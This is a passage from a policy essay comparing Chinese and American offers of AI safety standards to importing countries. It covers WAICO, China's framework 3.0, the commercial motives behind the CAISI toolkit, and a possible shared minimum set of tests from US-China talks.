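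Importing countries may understand safety differently from the way either supplier teaches it. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran made this proposal at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Iranian officials also asked for affordable access to models and computing power, and warned about military uses of AI. A country under sanctions has a more immediate worry about losing access to AI than about a model helping a terrorist.

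OhmyNews reports that China's framework 3.0 lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI, and that its principles include a right not to be forced to take sides. If these ideas spread, American security conditions will be harder to defend abroad. For example, a Malaysian operator could call a demand to screen its tenants a danger to safety and cite a published framework in support.

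### Teaching safety or selling products

Critics can reasonably call each offer market promotion. WAICO's priorities include matching suppliers with buyers, and Huawei presented its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many AI chips, at the conference that followed the signing. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists both governance documents and business agreements as achievements of the event. SESEC compares WAICO to China's Belt and Road infrastructure program and leaves open whether members will shape the rules or adopt Chinese ones.

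The American offer has the same problem. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes exports, and IFP recommends the toolkit partly to build trust in American models over competing ones. A toolkit made for that purpose might include tests that Chinese models fail and omit tests that American models fail.

A commercial motive doesn't make a test wrong. Importers can protect themselves by choosing some of the tests, running them on models from both countries and publishing the results. They could start with Inspect, Britain's free, open-source testing platform, which IFP suggests as an example for CAISI.

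### A common minimum

The US-China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 could make these choices easier if it produced even a short list of shared tests. American and Chinese guidance already overlaps on weapons knowledge. Both governments could agree on what counts as a pass and ask developers to test a highly capable model for such knowledge before publishing its weights. A Brazilian ministry could then write one standard into its tenders without appearing to favor either side. Mutual recognition would also be safer, since Brazil would know what a Chinese or American certificate meant.

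According to OhmyNews, the talks have reached the stage of designing safety indicators and ways to verify them. Agreement on the rest of the list will be harder, because Beijing includes political content among the risks of AI and Washington does not. Beijing also treats American export controls as a risk in themselves, so it could ask for easier access to chips in return for accepting a shared test.
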